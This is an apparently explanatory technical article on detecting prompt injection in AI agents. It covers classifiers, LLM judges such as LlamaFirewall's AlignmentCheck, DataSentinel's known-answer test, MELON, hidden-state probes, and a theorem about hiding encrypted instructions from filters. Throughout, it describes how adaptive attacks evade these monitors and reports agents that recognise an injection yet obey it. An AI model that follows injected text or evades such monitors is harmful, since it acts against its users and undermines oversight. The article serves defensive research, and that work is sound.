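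Checking more than one view of a page can catch more attacks. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B caught 74% of attacks in its best view and 88% when a flag in any of the three views counted. But this also increases the risk of false alarms, since one mistaken flag is enough to mark a harmless page as an attack. Some of the general models did worse on screenshots. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 dropped from 0.78 on its best text view to 0.38 on screenshots, while a version of BrowseSafe-Guard trained on screenshots reached 0.93.

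BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because it was trained on 29,500 pairs of pages from the same collection as the test pages. The test may also be too easy for every detector, because the collection includes only pages that the agent's classifier flagged or that matched a suspicious pattern. It therefore contains no injections that both checks missed. Even BrowseSafe-Guard's best false-positive rate, 1.4%, is above the 1% in the earlier example, where eleven out of twelve alarms were false.

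### Using a language model as the judge

A general language model can also use context if the developer supplies it. In the accountant's case, a judge that receives the user's question about wages along with the email could infer that the user never asked to send the payroll totals to anyone. Prompt Guard 2 could not, because it receives only the text of the email.

Meta combines both methods in LlamaFirewall, an open-source security system that it uses in its own products. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) describe its three parts in *LlamaFirewall*. Prompt Guard 2 screens incoming text, AlignmentCheck looks for signs that the agent has abandoned the user's goal, and CodeShield uses fixed rules to find insecure code that the agent has written. AlignmentCheck, which they consider experimental, is the language-model judge and uses Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to compare the agent's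 reasoning and tool calls with the user's original request. If the agent has departed from that request, LlamaFirewall stops it. Unlike an input filter, AlignmentCheck acts after the agent has read the hostile text but, ideally, before the agent does any damage.

AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks in a private Meta dataset, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a DeepLearning.AI article. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without protection, 3.3% with Prompt Guard 2 alone and 1.7% with LlamaFirewall. Most of the reduction therefore came from Prompt Guard 2, at least against that benchmark's fixed attacks. AlignmentCheck might matter more against the plainly worded injections that Prompt Guard 2 missed in Dhouib and colleagues' tests.

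The judge's main drawback is its cost. Screening 1,000 BrowseSafe++ pages cost about $0.18 with BrowseSafe-Guard and between $19 and $181 with the leading language models. The agent also has to wait for the judge's answer before reading each page, unless the developer lets it continue and risks having to stop it later.

Running a small classifier on everything and sending only the flagged items to a judge can reduce the cost. In the example of a million tool outputs, the classifier flags 10,940. If the judge performed as GPT-6 Astra did on HTML, it would confirm 917 of the 950 real attacks and 1,431 of the 9,990 false alarms, so 39% of the final alarms would be real, up from 9% with the classifier alone. At the prices above, the judge would cost about $200 to $2,000.

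This calculation assumes that the first filter and the judge make unrelated mistakes. Both may well flag harmless text that looks like an instruction, in which case the judge would remove fewer false alarms. The judge also cannot catch any of the 50 attacks that the first filter missed.

A judge may also refuse to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify between 25% and 30% of the BrowseSafe++ pages. Its false-positive rate was 6.5% on the HTML pages it classified, but counting each refusal as a flag raised it to 23.6%. If the software instead let refused pages through, an attacker could try to provoke a refusal. A small classifier avoids this problem because it always returns a score.

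The judge also has to read the attacker's text, which can contain instructions for the judge, as in Marco Buono's early example. BrowseSafe++ gives indirect evidence that a model can recognise an injection and still follow it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same attacked pages twice, once to classify and once while carrying out a user's task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, it had flagged that page as an attack in the classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 20% of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5.

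Those models were acting as agents when they obeyed, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an injection can change a judge's verdict. It does suggest that a separate check can help even when the judge and the agent are the same model. A judge also needs no tools and can be limited to answering yes or no, so an attacker who deceives it can get a hostile page past the filter but cannot make the judge itself send an email or delete a file.

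## DataSentinel: a detector trained against a simulated attacker

A language model that checks incoming text for injected instructions may follow them instead of flagging them. Known-answer detection uses this weakness by giving a model a small task with a known answer, along with the suspect text. If the model answers incorrectly, the software treats that as a sign that the text contains instructions. DataSentinel, a detector trained for this test, made almost no errors in the experiments its developers published in April 2025. By October, other researchers could evade it almost every time they tried.

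### A secret task as a test

Yohei Nakajima described the idea on Twitter in 2022. Before an agent reads a text, the software generates a random string of letters, such as DGDSGNH. It tells a second model, the detector, to repeat the string once and ignore whatever follows, then adds the text. The software flags the text if the string is missing from the detector's reply and otherwise treats it as clean.

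In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) give the example of a positive film review. The detector replied with the expected string, DGDSGNH, so the review passed. When the researchers added an unrelated task to the end of the review, the detector did that task and left out the string.

There are about 8 billion strings of seven letters, so an attacker cannot realistically guess the right one. The test measures only whether a text diverts a model from its task, so it doesn't depend on a description of what injections look like, which helps when good examples are scarce.

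Known-answer detection is not very reliable when the detector is an ordinary language model that has not been trained for the task. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, such a detector wrongly flagged between 1% and 10% of clean texts, depending on the kind of text, and missed up to 21% of injections whose wording an algorithm had optimised.

### The training game

DataSentinel fine-tunes the detector so that injections divert it more easily, but it still repeats the string after reading a clean text. It also prepares the detector for adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response to how the defence behaves. During training, a simulated attacker searches for texts that pass the check and still mislead the protected model, and DataSentinel then trains the detector to catch them.

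This is a minimax problem, in which one side tries to minimise a quantity that the other tries to maximise. In slightly simplified notation, the objective is

min over *g* of { mean over task pairs of max over *x′* of [ −*L*(*k*, *g*(*c* + *x′*)) − *α* *L*(*a*, *f*(*u* + *x′*)) ] + *β* × mean over clean texts of *L*(*k*, *g*(*c* + *x*)) }

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *g* | The detector, which training changes |
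| *f* | The protected model, which stays the same |
| *k* | The secret string |
| *c* | The instruction to repeat *k* |
| *u* | The genuine instruction to the protected model |
| *x*, *x′* | A clean text and a poisoned one |
| *a* | The answer the attacker wants from the protected model |
| *L* | The loss, which is low when a model is likely to give the stated answer |
| *α*, *β* | Weights, both set to 1 in the main experiments |

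The plus signs inside the brackets of *g* and *f* join an instruction to a text. A task pair consists of a genuine task and one the attacker wants done instead. The loss is cross-entropy, as for Prompt Guard 2. Here it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model produces the answer.

The attacker chooses *x′* to make both losses in the square brackets small. A small first loss means the detector repeats the string, and a small second loss means the protected model gives the attacker's answer. Training the detector instead raises the first loss for poisoned texts while keeping the loss for clean texts low. It cannot affect the second loss, which does not involve *g*.

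Suppose the detector repeats the string with a probability of 90% after a clean text and 20% after a poisoned one. Its part of the objective is −1.61 + 0.11 = −1.50. If training cuts the 20% to 1% and the 90% doesn't change, the total falls to −4.61 + 0.11 = −4.50, which is better for the defender.

Training alternates between the simulated attacker and the detector for three rounds, with one held fixed while the other changes. In each round, the attacker first revises a short stretch of each poisoned text, using the same wording in all the texts to save computation. The detector is then updated in 500 small steps. The simulated attacker knows the secret string, which a real one would not. Every training task was to write a short summary of a text. Training took about three hours on one graphics processor, which would cost $0.90 to rent.

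### Near-zero errors in the original tests

Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven language tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarising, each of which could serve as the genuine task or the attacker's. They made 35,700 poisoned texts using nine existing attacks, six written by hand and three optimised by an algorithm. Two of the attacks instead aimed to make the application refuse its work or reveal the developer's instructions. DataSentinel caught every poisoned text in most combinations of attack and tasks, and missed no more than 7% in any of them.

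DataSentinel wrongly flagged at most one of 700 clean texts. That is an excellent result, but a sample of 700 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.8%. In the earlier example of a million tool outputs, that rate would produce about 8,000 false alarms for 1,000 attacks. The tests also used only single exchanges without tools. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DataSentinel may flag harmless instructions, which are common in an agent's inbox.

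The check took 1.6 seconds per text, about a tenth of the time the protected model needed for its task. A smaller detector with about a billion parameters was almost as accurate and took 0.7 seconds.

The researchers also tried three adaptive attacks, each with sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) as the attacker's task. DataSentinel caught the two handwritten attacks every time. The table shows how many of the optimised attacks got past it and two weaker detectors.

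| Detector | Missed when the genuine task was different | Missed when both tasks were the same |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 18–53% | 93% |
| Trained without a simulated attacker | 16–43% | 96% |
| DataSentinel | 0–6% | 87% |

Training against a simulated attacker clearly helped when the attacker's task differed from the user's. When the two tasks were the same, the attacker could mislead the model about the answer without giving it a new instruction, so the detector had no competing instruction to follow. Known-answer detection has the same weakness when an agent's memory contains a false bank account number.

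### How a poisoned text can pass the check

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences, including DataSentinel, with methods adapted to each one. They gave the protected model either sentiment analysis or spam detection and tried to make it do the other. The poisoned texts got past the detector in every case, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have with no defence. In Liu and colleagues' own adaptive test, DataSentinel had missed only 1% of attempts to turn spam detection into sentiment analysis.

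Known-answer detection assumes that a text able to divert the protected model will also divert the detector. But the two models receive different instructions along with the text, so they can react differently. The same text can pass the check, because the detector still repeats its string, and then make the protected model do what the attacker wants.

Liu and colleagues had already seen signs of this in a related experiment. They took two models that other researchers had trained to resist injection, and used each as both detector and protected model. As detectors, the models missed 99% and 95% of the adaptive attacks. Of the missed attacks, 5% and 4% still worked, even though a model that ignores an injection during the check might be expected to ignore it afterwards.

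Getting past the detector may not require much expertise either. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, reports that AI coding assistants such as Claude Code could read a defence's code, work out its hidden assumptions and write attacks tailored to them. These attacks raised success rates by up to 50–60% across three defences, DataSentinel, MELON and DRIFT. It is fair to test DataSentinel against an attacker who has read its code, because Liu and colleagues assumed that attackers would know everything about the detector except the secret string.

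### MELON: comparing two runs of the agent

*MELON* (2025) describes a defence that checks the agent's actions instead of asking a detector to repeat a string. The software runs the agent twice with the same tool outputs, once on the user's request and once on a neutral request, such as one for a summary. If both runs make a similar tool call, something in the tool outputs probably caused it, so the software raises an alarm.

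For example, a user asks an agent to find a free afternoon for a meeting. In the normal run, the agent searches the calendar and reads some emails. In the second run, it has no reason to send anything. If both runs try to forward a document to the same stranger, the instruction must have come from an email. This comparison can catch a politely worded request that a text classifier would pass, but it requires extra computation. It might also raise a false alarm when the user wants the agent to carry out a request in an email.

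MELON's second run is like the secret task, because it tests the agent under conditions that the attacker supposedly does not know. A poisoned text can evade MELON if it triggers the harmful call under the user's request but not under the neutral one. On an agent running Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Nasr and colleagues' automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked and 95% of the time with full information. Human testers found another 69 successful injections.

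### Whether better training could close the gap

DataSentinel's training follows the most promising approach, which is to optimise new attacks during training. Nasr and colleagues point out that, in earlier work on image classifiers, only this kind of training gave meaningful robustness. The protection extended only to the kinds of attack used. DataSentinel's simulated attacker could change only a short stretch of each text, and its tasks were all of one type, so it covered a small part of what a real attacker might try.

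In *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of DataSentinel's training by testing both DataSentinel and the underlying model without that training against an attack adapted to known-answer detection.

| Measure, by task | Untrained model | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Clean texts wrongly flagged | 79–100% | 0–1% |
| Ordinary injections missed | 0.8–8.5% | 0% |
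| Adapted injections missed | 4.5–11.7% | 46.5–98.7% |

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made the detector much worse against adapted attacks. But the untrained model flagged nearly everything, including clean texts, so its flagging of attacks is weak evidence that it could recognise them. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the untrained model raised far fewer false alarms, and neither team explains the difference. Training produced a detector that could tell clean texts from ordinary injections but could not withstand an attacker who had studied it. DataSentinel did best when the attacker's task was summarising, the type of task used in training, but it still missed almost half of those attacks.

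Choudhary and colleagues doubt that adding such attacks to the training data would solve the problem, because an attacker can reword them in practically unlimited ways. The two training goals also conflict, because the detector has to follow planted instructions readily but must not let them determine whether it labels the text clean. They recommend a detector that judges the text without following instructions in it, as an ordinary classifier does. This would remove the conflict but bring back the classifier's problems. An ordinary classifier that Liu and colleagues trained against a simulated attacker wrongly flagged between 30% and 72% of clean texts.

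Other defences have the same difficulty. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to attack eight defences, using only the protected systems' responses as feedback. They found that current defences could not both stay useful on harmless tasks and resist adaptive attacks.

### A theorem about filters weaker than the model

Experiments can show that particular filters fail, but a better filter might still be possible. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, no efficient input filter can work. They discuss users who write harmful prompts, but the argument applies equally to text from a third party. It rests on three assumptions:

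- The filter does far less computation than the model it protects. Its developers can query the model while training the filter, but the filter has no full access to the model's internals in use.
- Harmless inputs vary widely enough to leave room for a hidden message.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

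The puzzle in the proof involves repeatedly squaring a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two secret primes. For example, if *n* is 33, starting from 2 and squaring ten times gives the remainders 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16.

Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can skip most of this work. They calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 20 to get a remainder of 4, and compute the solution, 2⁴ = 16. The shortcut stays fast with very large primes and an enormous number of squarings, but anyone without the primes apparently has to do every squaring in turn. This is an assumption, because nobody has proved that there is no faster way.

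Ball and colleagues start with any language model and construct a second one that responds the same way to almost all harmless inputs but can also recover an encrypted instruction hidden in the word choices of an ordinary-looking text. The decryption key is the solution to a time-lock puzzle, which the attacker knows and the model has enough computation to find. A much faster filter cannot solve the puzzle in time, so it cannot tell the text from a harmless one. Its detection rate will be almost the same as its false-positive rate at any threshold.

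More precisely, if the puzzle takes *t* steps to solve, the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than *t*^ε, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1. A stronger version covers filters that use more computation than the model, but only if the model and the attacker share a secret key or the model has a public key the attacker can use.

The theorem shows that at least one model can't be protected by any such filter, but it doesn't show that this is true of every model. The model in the proof searches its inputs for hidden puzzles and solves them, and there is no reason to think that Copilot does the same. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum that stole over $60 million. Even so, a filter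 could still be useful, because the theorem, like the SMSR proof about memory filters, only rules out guaranteed protection.

The theorem also doesn't explain why DataSentinel and MELON failed, because neither defence was much weaker than the model it protected. DataSentinel's detector had 7 billion parameters and protected a model with 8 billion, while MELON runs the agent's own model twice. The texts that got past them also contained readable language, not encrypted messages.

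Ball and colleagues also argue that a filter as capable as the model would be of little use, because an operator could use the filter in place of the model. The BrowseSafe++ tests suggest otherwise, because models often flagged injections that they followed when acting as agents. The theorem does not rule out a filter that reads the protected model's internal activity, because the proof assumes that the filter is outside the model.

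## Probes that read the agent's internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that filters inputs by reading the numbers a language model computes as it processes a text, instead of the text itself. It adds almost no computation, because the agent's model has to compute those numbers anyway. In August 2026 researchers reported probes that achieved an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 at detecting whether an agent had just read an injection. In October another team scored almost as well on the same kind of test using only the agent's position in the conversation and the length of the text. Retraining the probes on matched harmless examples removed most of their false alarms, but results in unfamiliar applications were mixed.

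### From hidden states to a score

A model passes each token's embedding, a list of numbers, through a series of layers. Each layer adjusts the list, partly using the lists of earlier tokens. The list that leaves a layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from Alibaba, each token has 28 hidden states, one per layer, and each hidden state has 3,584 numbers.

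A probe usually reads the hidden state of the last token before the agent's reply, because that state can contain information from all the text before it. The probe therefore gives its score before the agent writes anything or calls a tool.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant:

*z* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

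where the *h* values are the hidden state, the *w* values are the weights and *b* is the constant. The logistic function converts this sum into a score between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

If a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the probe had weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, then *z* would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and *p* would be 0.82, which is above the usual threshold of 0.5. Training adjusts the probe's weights and constant to minimise the cross-entropy loss, the same loss used for Prompt Guard 2, but leaves the language model unchanged.

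A probe scores a hidden state with a few thousand multiplications, whereas Prompt Guard 2 is a separate model that has to run on every text. But the probe, like Ye and colleagues' classifier, requires the operator to have access to the internals of the agent's model.

Like a small text classifier, a probe can serve as a first screen before a slower second check, such as a language-model judge. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this arrangement to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a fast first stage discarded most of the candidates and left the heavier computation for the doubtful ones. A false alarm from a first screen leads only to one more check, so the screen can raise more of them than a filter that blocks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) makes this argument about Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks. But a probe that flags too much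 triggers the second check so often that it saves little computation.

### High scores on eight models

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes on eight open-weight models ranging from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They ran the models as agents on AgentDojo, using six kinds of attack and four versions of the agent's standing instructions. Each time an agent was about to act, they recorded its hidden states. They labelled that moment positive if the latest tool output contained an injection, whether or not the agent then obeyed it.

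Dong and colleagues trained the probes on eight combinations of application, attack and instructions. The strictest test used 16 combinations in which all three were new. The best probe for each model scored between 0.934 and 0.979, while random weights scored close to 0.5. They chose the best layer for each model by its score on this test, so the figures are slightly inflated.

The probes needed little training data and transferred well. A probe on Qwen3-8B reached 0.909 with 256 examples, and a probe trained on English conversations scored 0.940 on Chinese ones. The Qwen3-8B probe also worked on transcripts from other models' agents, so a small open model could perhaps screen text for a closed one, but running the extra model would use some of the computation that probes save.

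Dong and colleagues also used the probes to trigger a defence. When the score passed 0.5, the software began the model's reasoning with a short warning about injected instructions and repeated it for the next three turns. On a set of difficult attacks, this cut the attacks' success rate on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. Giving the warning at every turn worked about as well against attacks but reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 65.6% to 54.3%. With probe-triggered warnings, the agent completed 69.1%.

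### Shortcut learning

A classifier learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones, which may not be what its developers intended. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The text filters that flagged harmless sentences for containing the word "ignore" had learned such a shortcut.

Dong and colleagues compared each probe's score on its training data with its score on the strict test, and found that the gap shrank as they added training examples. This suggests that the probes relied less on quirks of particular examples. However, the comparison cannot reveal a shortcut that is present throughout AgentDojo, because the training and test data would both contain it.

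*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, June 2026) showed how misleading a high score can be. In an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that works from screenshots of web pages, a probe separated pages with a hostile banner from clean pages with an AUROC of 0.998. It separated pages with gibberish banners of the same length from clean pages equally well, and it could not tell hostile banners from gibberish ones (0.489). It scored 0.718 at telling hostile banners from banners with harmless commands, so it may have responded partly to meaning. These comparisons are uncertain because they rest on only 20 test runs.

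For injections in text, Li and colleagues found that their probes scored 0.705 and 0.771, while four numbers describing the step and the length of the prompt scored a perfect 1.000. But one of the four was the difference in length between a prompt and its clean version, which guarantees a perfect score because it is zero for every clean prompt. A monitor in real use would have no clean version to compare with.

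### A test that seven numbers can pass

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) examined six text agents without relying on that comparison. The question matters in practice because Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. Kale and Vishwanath used open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters and collected about 23,000 AgentDojo runs for each. They first trained what they call standard probes, using Dong and colleagues' method.

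In the usual test, the harmless examples are other moments from the same attacked runs, either before the agent reached the injection or after it had moved on to another tool output. Some are easy to rule out, such as those from the start of a run, when the agent has read only the user's request. AgentDojo also places its injections at predictable points, and an injection usually makes the tool output longer.

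To test these clues on their own, Kale and Vishwanath trained a logistic classifier on seven numbers computed without hidden states. Four describe the agent's position: the step number, the number of messages so far, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the whole prompt, the latest tool output, and all tool outputs combined.

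This baseline scored 0.96 to 0.98 in applications from its training data and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The standard probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. The four position numbers alone reached 0.80 to 0.86. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a probe has detected an injection. The clues come from how AgentDojo is built, so a probe that relies on them may fail on real traffic, where injections can arrive at any point.

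### Clean twins and harmless look-alikes

A fairer test keeps the moment the same and changes only what the agent reads. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill described in a file. Kale and Vishwanath compared five versions of the moment just after the agent opens the file:

- In the real attack, the file contains the attacker's request in a formatted block that poses as a message from the user.
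- In the plain-text attack, it contains the same request without the formatting.
- The clean twin comes from a run of the same task with no injection.
- The harmless look-alike has the same formatted block, but with a harmless notice inside, such as a meeting's new time.
- The harmless instruction is an ordinary request to a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop.

A good probe should flag only the two attacks. The standard probes did pick up some signal from the injection itself, since they ranked the real attack above its clean twin with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications. But at the default threshold of 0.5, they also flagged most of the harmless cases. A probe that flags a clean twin is responding to the moment in the conversation, because the file contains nothing hostile, and one that flags a look-alike is responding mostly to the formatting.

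Kale and Vishwanath then trained new probes, adding clean twins and look-alikes to the harmless examples and plain-text attacks to the hostile ones. They also included every other moment from the clean runs, so that position alone no longer predicted the label. They reserved separate sentences for the test look-alikes and did not train on harmless instructions. The table gives the median share of each case that the probes flagged at the default threshold.

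| Case | Standard, familiar applications | Retrained, familiar applications | Standard, new applications | Retrained, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text attacks | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |

In familiar applications, the retrained probes kept nearly all of their ability to catch attacks. Their median AUROC against clean twins rose to 0.98.

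The retrained probes also used a different fitting method, which penalises large weights. To separate the effect of the method from that of the new data, Kale and Vishwanath used the new method to train probes on the old examples. Those probes still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes. The new data therefore account for about two-thirds of the improvement on clean twins and nearly all of it on look-alikes.

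Each addition mainly removed the shortcut it targeted. With the same fitting method and layer throughout, adding only clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but the probes still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the probes still flagged 37% of twins. An equal number of clean examples from other points in the conversation helped much less than the twins. Developers therefore need harmless examples that closely match the attacks, because adding more ordinary text is a poor substitute.

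The repair carried over only partly to other kinds of formatting. All the harmless look-alikes in the training data imitated one style of attack. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other styles, the retrained probes flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 92% for the same method trained on the old data. That 49% was still more than four times the rate for the style in the training set.

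### What the false alarms cost

Kale and Vishwanath estimated the number of second checks for a service in which 1% of tool outputs contain an attack. That rate is close to the rate of manipulated résumés but far above the rate for web pages. They counted an attack as successful if the agent fell for it in their runs, and as caught if the probe flagged it, which assumes the second check never misses. The stricter threshold flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. The table gives medians for familiar applications.

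| Threshold | Probe | Second checks per million tool outputs | Successful attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (0.5) | Standard | 315,000 | 100% |
| Default (0.5) | Retrained | 74,000 | 99% |
| Stricter | Standard | 20,000 | 79% |
| Stricter | New fitting method, old data | 45,000 | 91% |
| Stricter | Retrained | 21,000 | 95% |

If each check takes one second, the default threshold would require about 88 hours of checking with the standard probe and 21 hours with the retrained one. Even the retrained probe's 74,000 checks are a lot for 10,000 attacks, so the stricter threshold is more practical. At that threshold, the improved fitting method accounts for most of the increase in attacks caught, and the new data roughly halve the number of checks.

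The 95% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 48 to 163 successful attacks per model. The improvement over the standard probe was statistically significant for three of the six models.

These estimates also assume that normal tool outputs resemble AgentDojo's, but a real inbox contains many more requests meant for people. Kale and Vishwanath project that if half of all normal outputs contained a harmless instruction, the default threshold would produce 611,000 checks with the standard probe and 191,000 with the retrained one.

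### What the probes lost in new applications

To test whether probes work on unfamiliar applications, Kale and Vishwanath trained them on two of AgentDojo's four applications and tested them on the other two. The retrained probes still raised few false alarms, but their scores were lower overall. At the default threshold they caught only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probes. Training on a third application did not close the gap.

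The effect of retraining depended heavily on the model. With thresholds that flagged 5% of clean twins, the retrained probe on Gemma-4-31B caught 82% of attacks, while the standard one caught 30%. On Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the retrained probe did slightly worse than the standard one, catching 54% against 59%. Some of the misses may matter little, because for four of the models, the attacks that the retrained probe missed succeeded far less often than those it caught.

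The results also depend on how the operator sets the threshold. When Kale and Vishwanath reused the strict threshold from the training applications, the retrained probes caught 82% of successful attacks with fewer checks than the standard probes, which caught 80%. When they instead chose thresholds that flagged 1% of the new application's own normal outputs, the standard probes caught 87% and the retrained ones 74%, with a similar number of checks. Most clean twins score below this second kind of threshold, so the position shortcut causes few false alarms, and most successful attacks still score above it. An operator who can calibrate a probe on plenty of local traffic may therefore gain little from retraining, unless that traffic contains many harmless instructions.

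Hidden states may not be necessary. A much simpler filter used only counts of words and word pairs in the latest tool output. Trained on the matched examples, it flagged only 8% of clean twins and 4% of look-alikes in familiar applications, and at the stricter threshold it caught a median 100% of successful attacks. AgentDojo has only a few attack styles, which probably helps a filter that counts words. In new applications, the filter caught 87% of attacks with a threshold set on local traffic. With a threshold carried over from training, it caught only 38%, compared with 82% for the retrained probes. The probes' main advantage was therefore that their thresholds worked better in new applications. They also needed little compute and were better at detecting plain-text attacks.

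Neither Dong and colleagues nor Kale and Vishwanath tested a probe against attackers who optimise their text to evade it, so the main open question is how well probes resist such attacks.

### Whether the injection is present, and whether the agent will obey it

Both teams labelled their examples by whether an injection was present. Many injections fail, and if a filter detects those best, its score may overstate how well it protects an agent. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five internal signals on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each of two models, scoring the attacks that worked separately from those that failed.

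One signal is the exposure probe from Dong and colleagues. PIShield is another probe, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones. Gupta and Tembey trained a classifier on the output of J-lens, an Anthropic tool that translates hidden states into words the model might later use. Attention Tracker uses the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and gives a high score when attention moves away from the user's instruction. The role score, adapted from Ye and colleagues, measures how closely outside text resembles a system message inside the model. The table gives each signal's AUROC against the harmless prompts.

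| Signal | Qwen3.6-35B, attacks that worked | Qwen3.6-35B, attacks that failed | Gemma-4-26B, attacks that worked | Gemma-4-26B, attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role score | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

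On both models, PIShield and J-lens were better at detecting attacks that failed, while the other three were better at detecting attacks that worked. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection leaves a strong trace but is easy for the model to reject, while a subtler one may leave a weaker trace but influence the reply more. They cite an earlier result from Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 turns in which the exposure probe had flagged a real injection. In 47% of them, Qwen3-8B's written reasoning acknowledged the risk, but its next action did nothing to avoid it.

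The comparison has weaknesses. It used single prompts, and Gupta and Tembey had to adapt several of the methods to fit them. They also used the same recipe to rewrite some failed attacks until they worked. These rewritten attacks made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so a signal could have responded to the recipe instead of to whether the model followed the attack. But the pattern was the same on Qwen, where rewritten attacks made up only 53 of 800.

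*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to train two probes, one to detect an injection and one to predict whether the model would obey it. It rejects a text only if both results are positive. The two probes relied on largely different parts of the attention mechanism. In one test on Qwen3-8B, 322 of 500 attacks failed without any defence. The detection probe alone rejected all 322, although the model would still have done the user's task correctly. The pair rejected only 12.4% of them, but let through successful attacks equal to 1.6% of the total. The test used single exchanges, whereas in an agent's loop an injection that the filter lets through stays in the context and could still take effect at a later step.

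A signal that predicts whether an agent will obey an injected instruction may not cause it to obey. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) edited an agent's hidden states during AgentDojo attacks. Edits at the injected text or just before the agent acted made attacks less successful, but edits at random positions had little effect. In controlled tests on Qwen models, a probe could tell instructions from data at earlier layers than those where edits strongly changed which tool the model chose.

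Prediction also has a limit when the agent reasons before acting. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed AgentDojo runs up to the point where the agent read an injection, then let it continue from there several times. They measured how much of the outcome was already settled at that point:

*V* = variance of *p* between situations / [*m*(1 − *m*)]

where *p* is the chance that the agent obeys in a given situation and *m* is the average of *p* over all situations. If every situation always ends the same way, *V* is 1. If the agent obeys 80% of the time in half the situations and 20% in the rest, *V* is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36.

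For Qwen3-8B, *V* was 0.91 with reasoning off and 0.62 with it on. A probe that reads the hidden state before the reasoning starts can still detect an injection, because the injected text is already in the context, but it cannot predict the part of the outcome that is not yet settled. The size of the effect varied by model, and *V* was only 0.52 for Gemini 2.5 Flash even without reasoning. Jia and colleagues found that strong language models could identify a planted action from the tool call with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. Such a check has to stop the call before the software runs it.

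## Two tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence

Most of the detection rates given so far come from static tests, which run a defence against a fixed list of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises each attack based on how the defence responds. In October 2025 researchers reported that adaptive attacks got past three well-known filters in 90% or more of test scenarios and past a fourth in 71%. By late 2026 developers had made their leading models much harder to hijack, even without a filter. But in November 2026 Google DeepMind reported that a new automated attacker had succeeded in about a third of scenarios against the most robust of seven models.

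### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates security

Suppose a filter catches 99 of the 100 attacks on a list. A static test measures how often the filter fails on known attacks, so it gives an attack success rate of 1%. But an attacker who finds the one attack that gets through can keep sending it and succeed every time.

Developers also tend to build a defence from examples of known attacks and then test it on similar ones. In most of machine learning, a system that does well only on familiar cases is still of some use, but Nasr and colleagues argue that security is different because attackers look for unfamiliar cases. They found that the defences that stopped nearly all attacks in public tests were often among the easiest to break.

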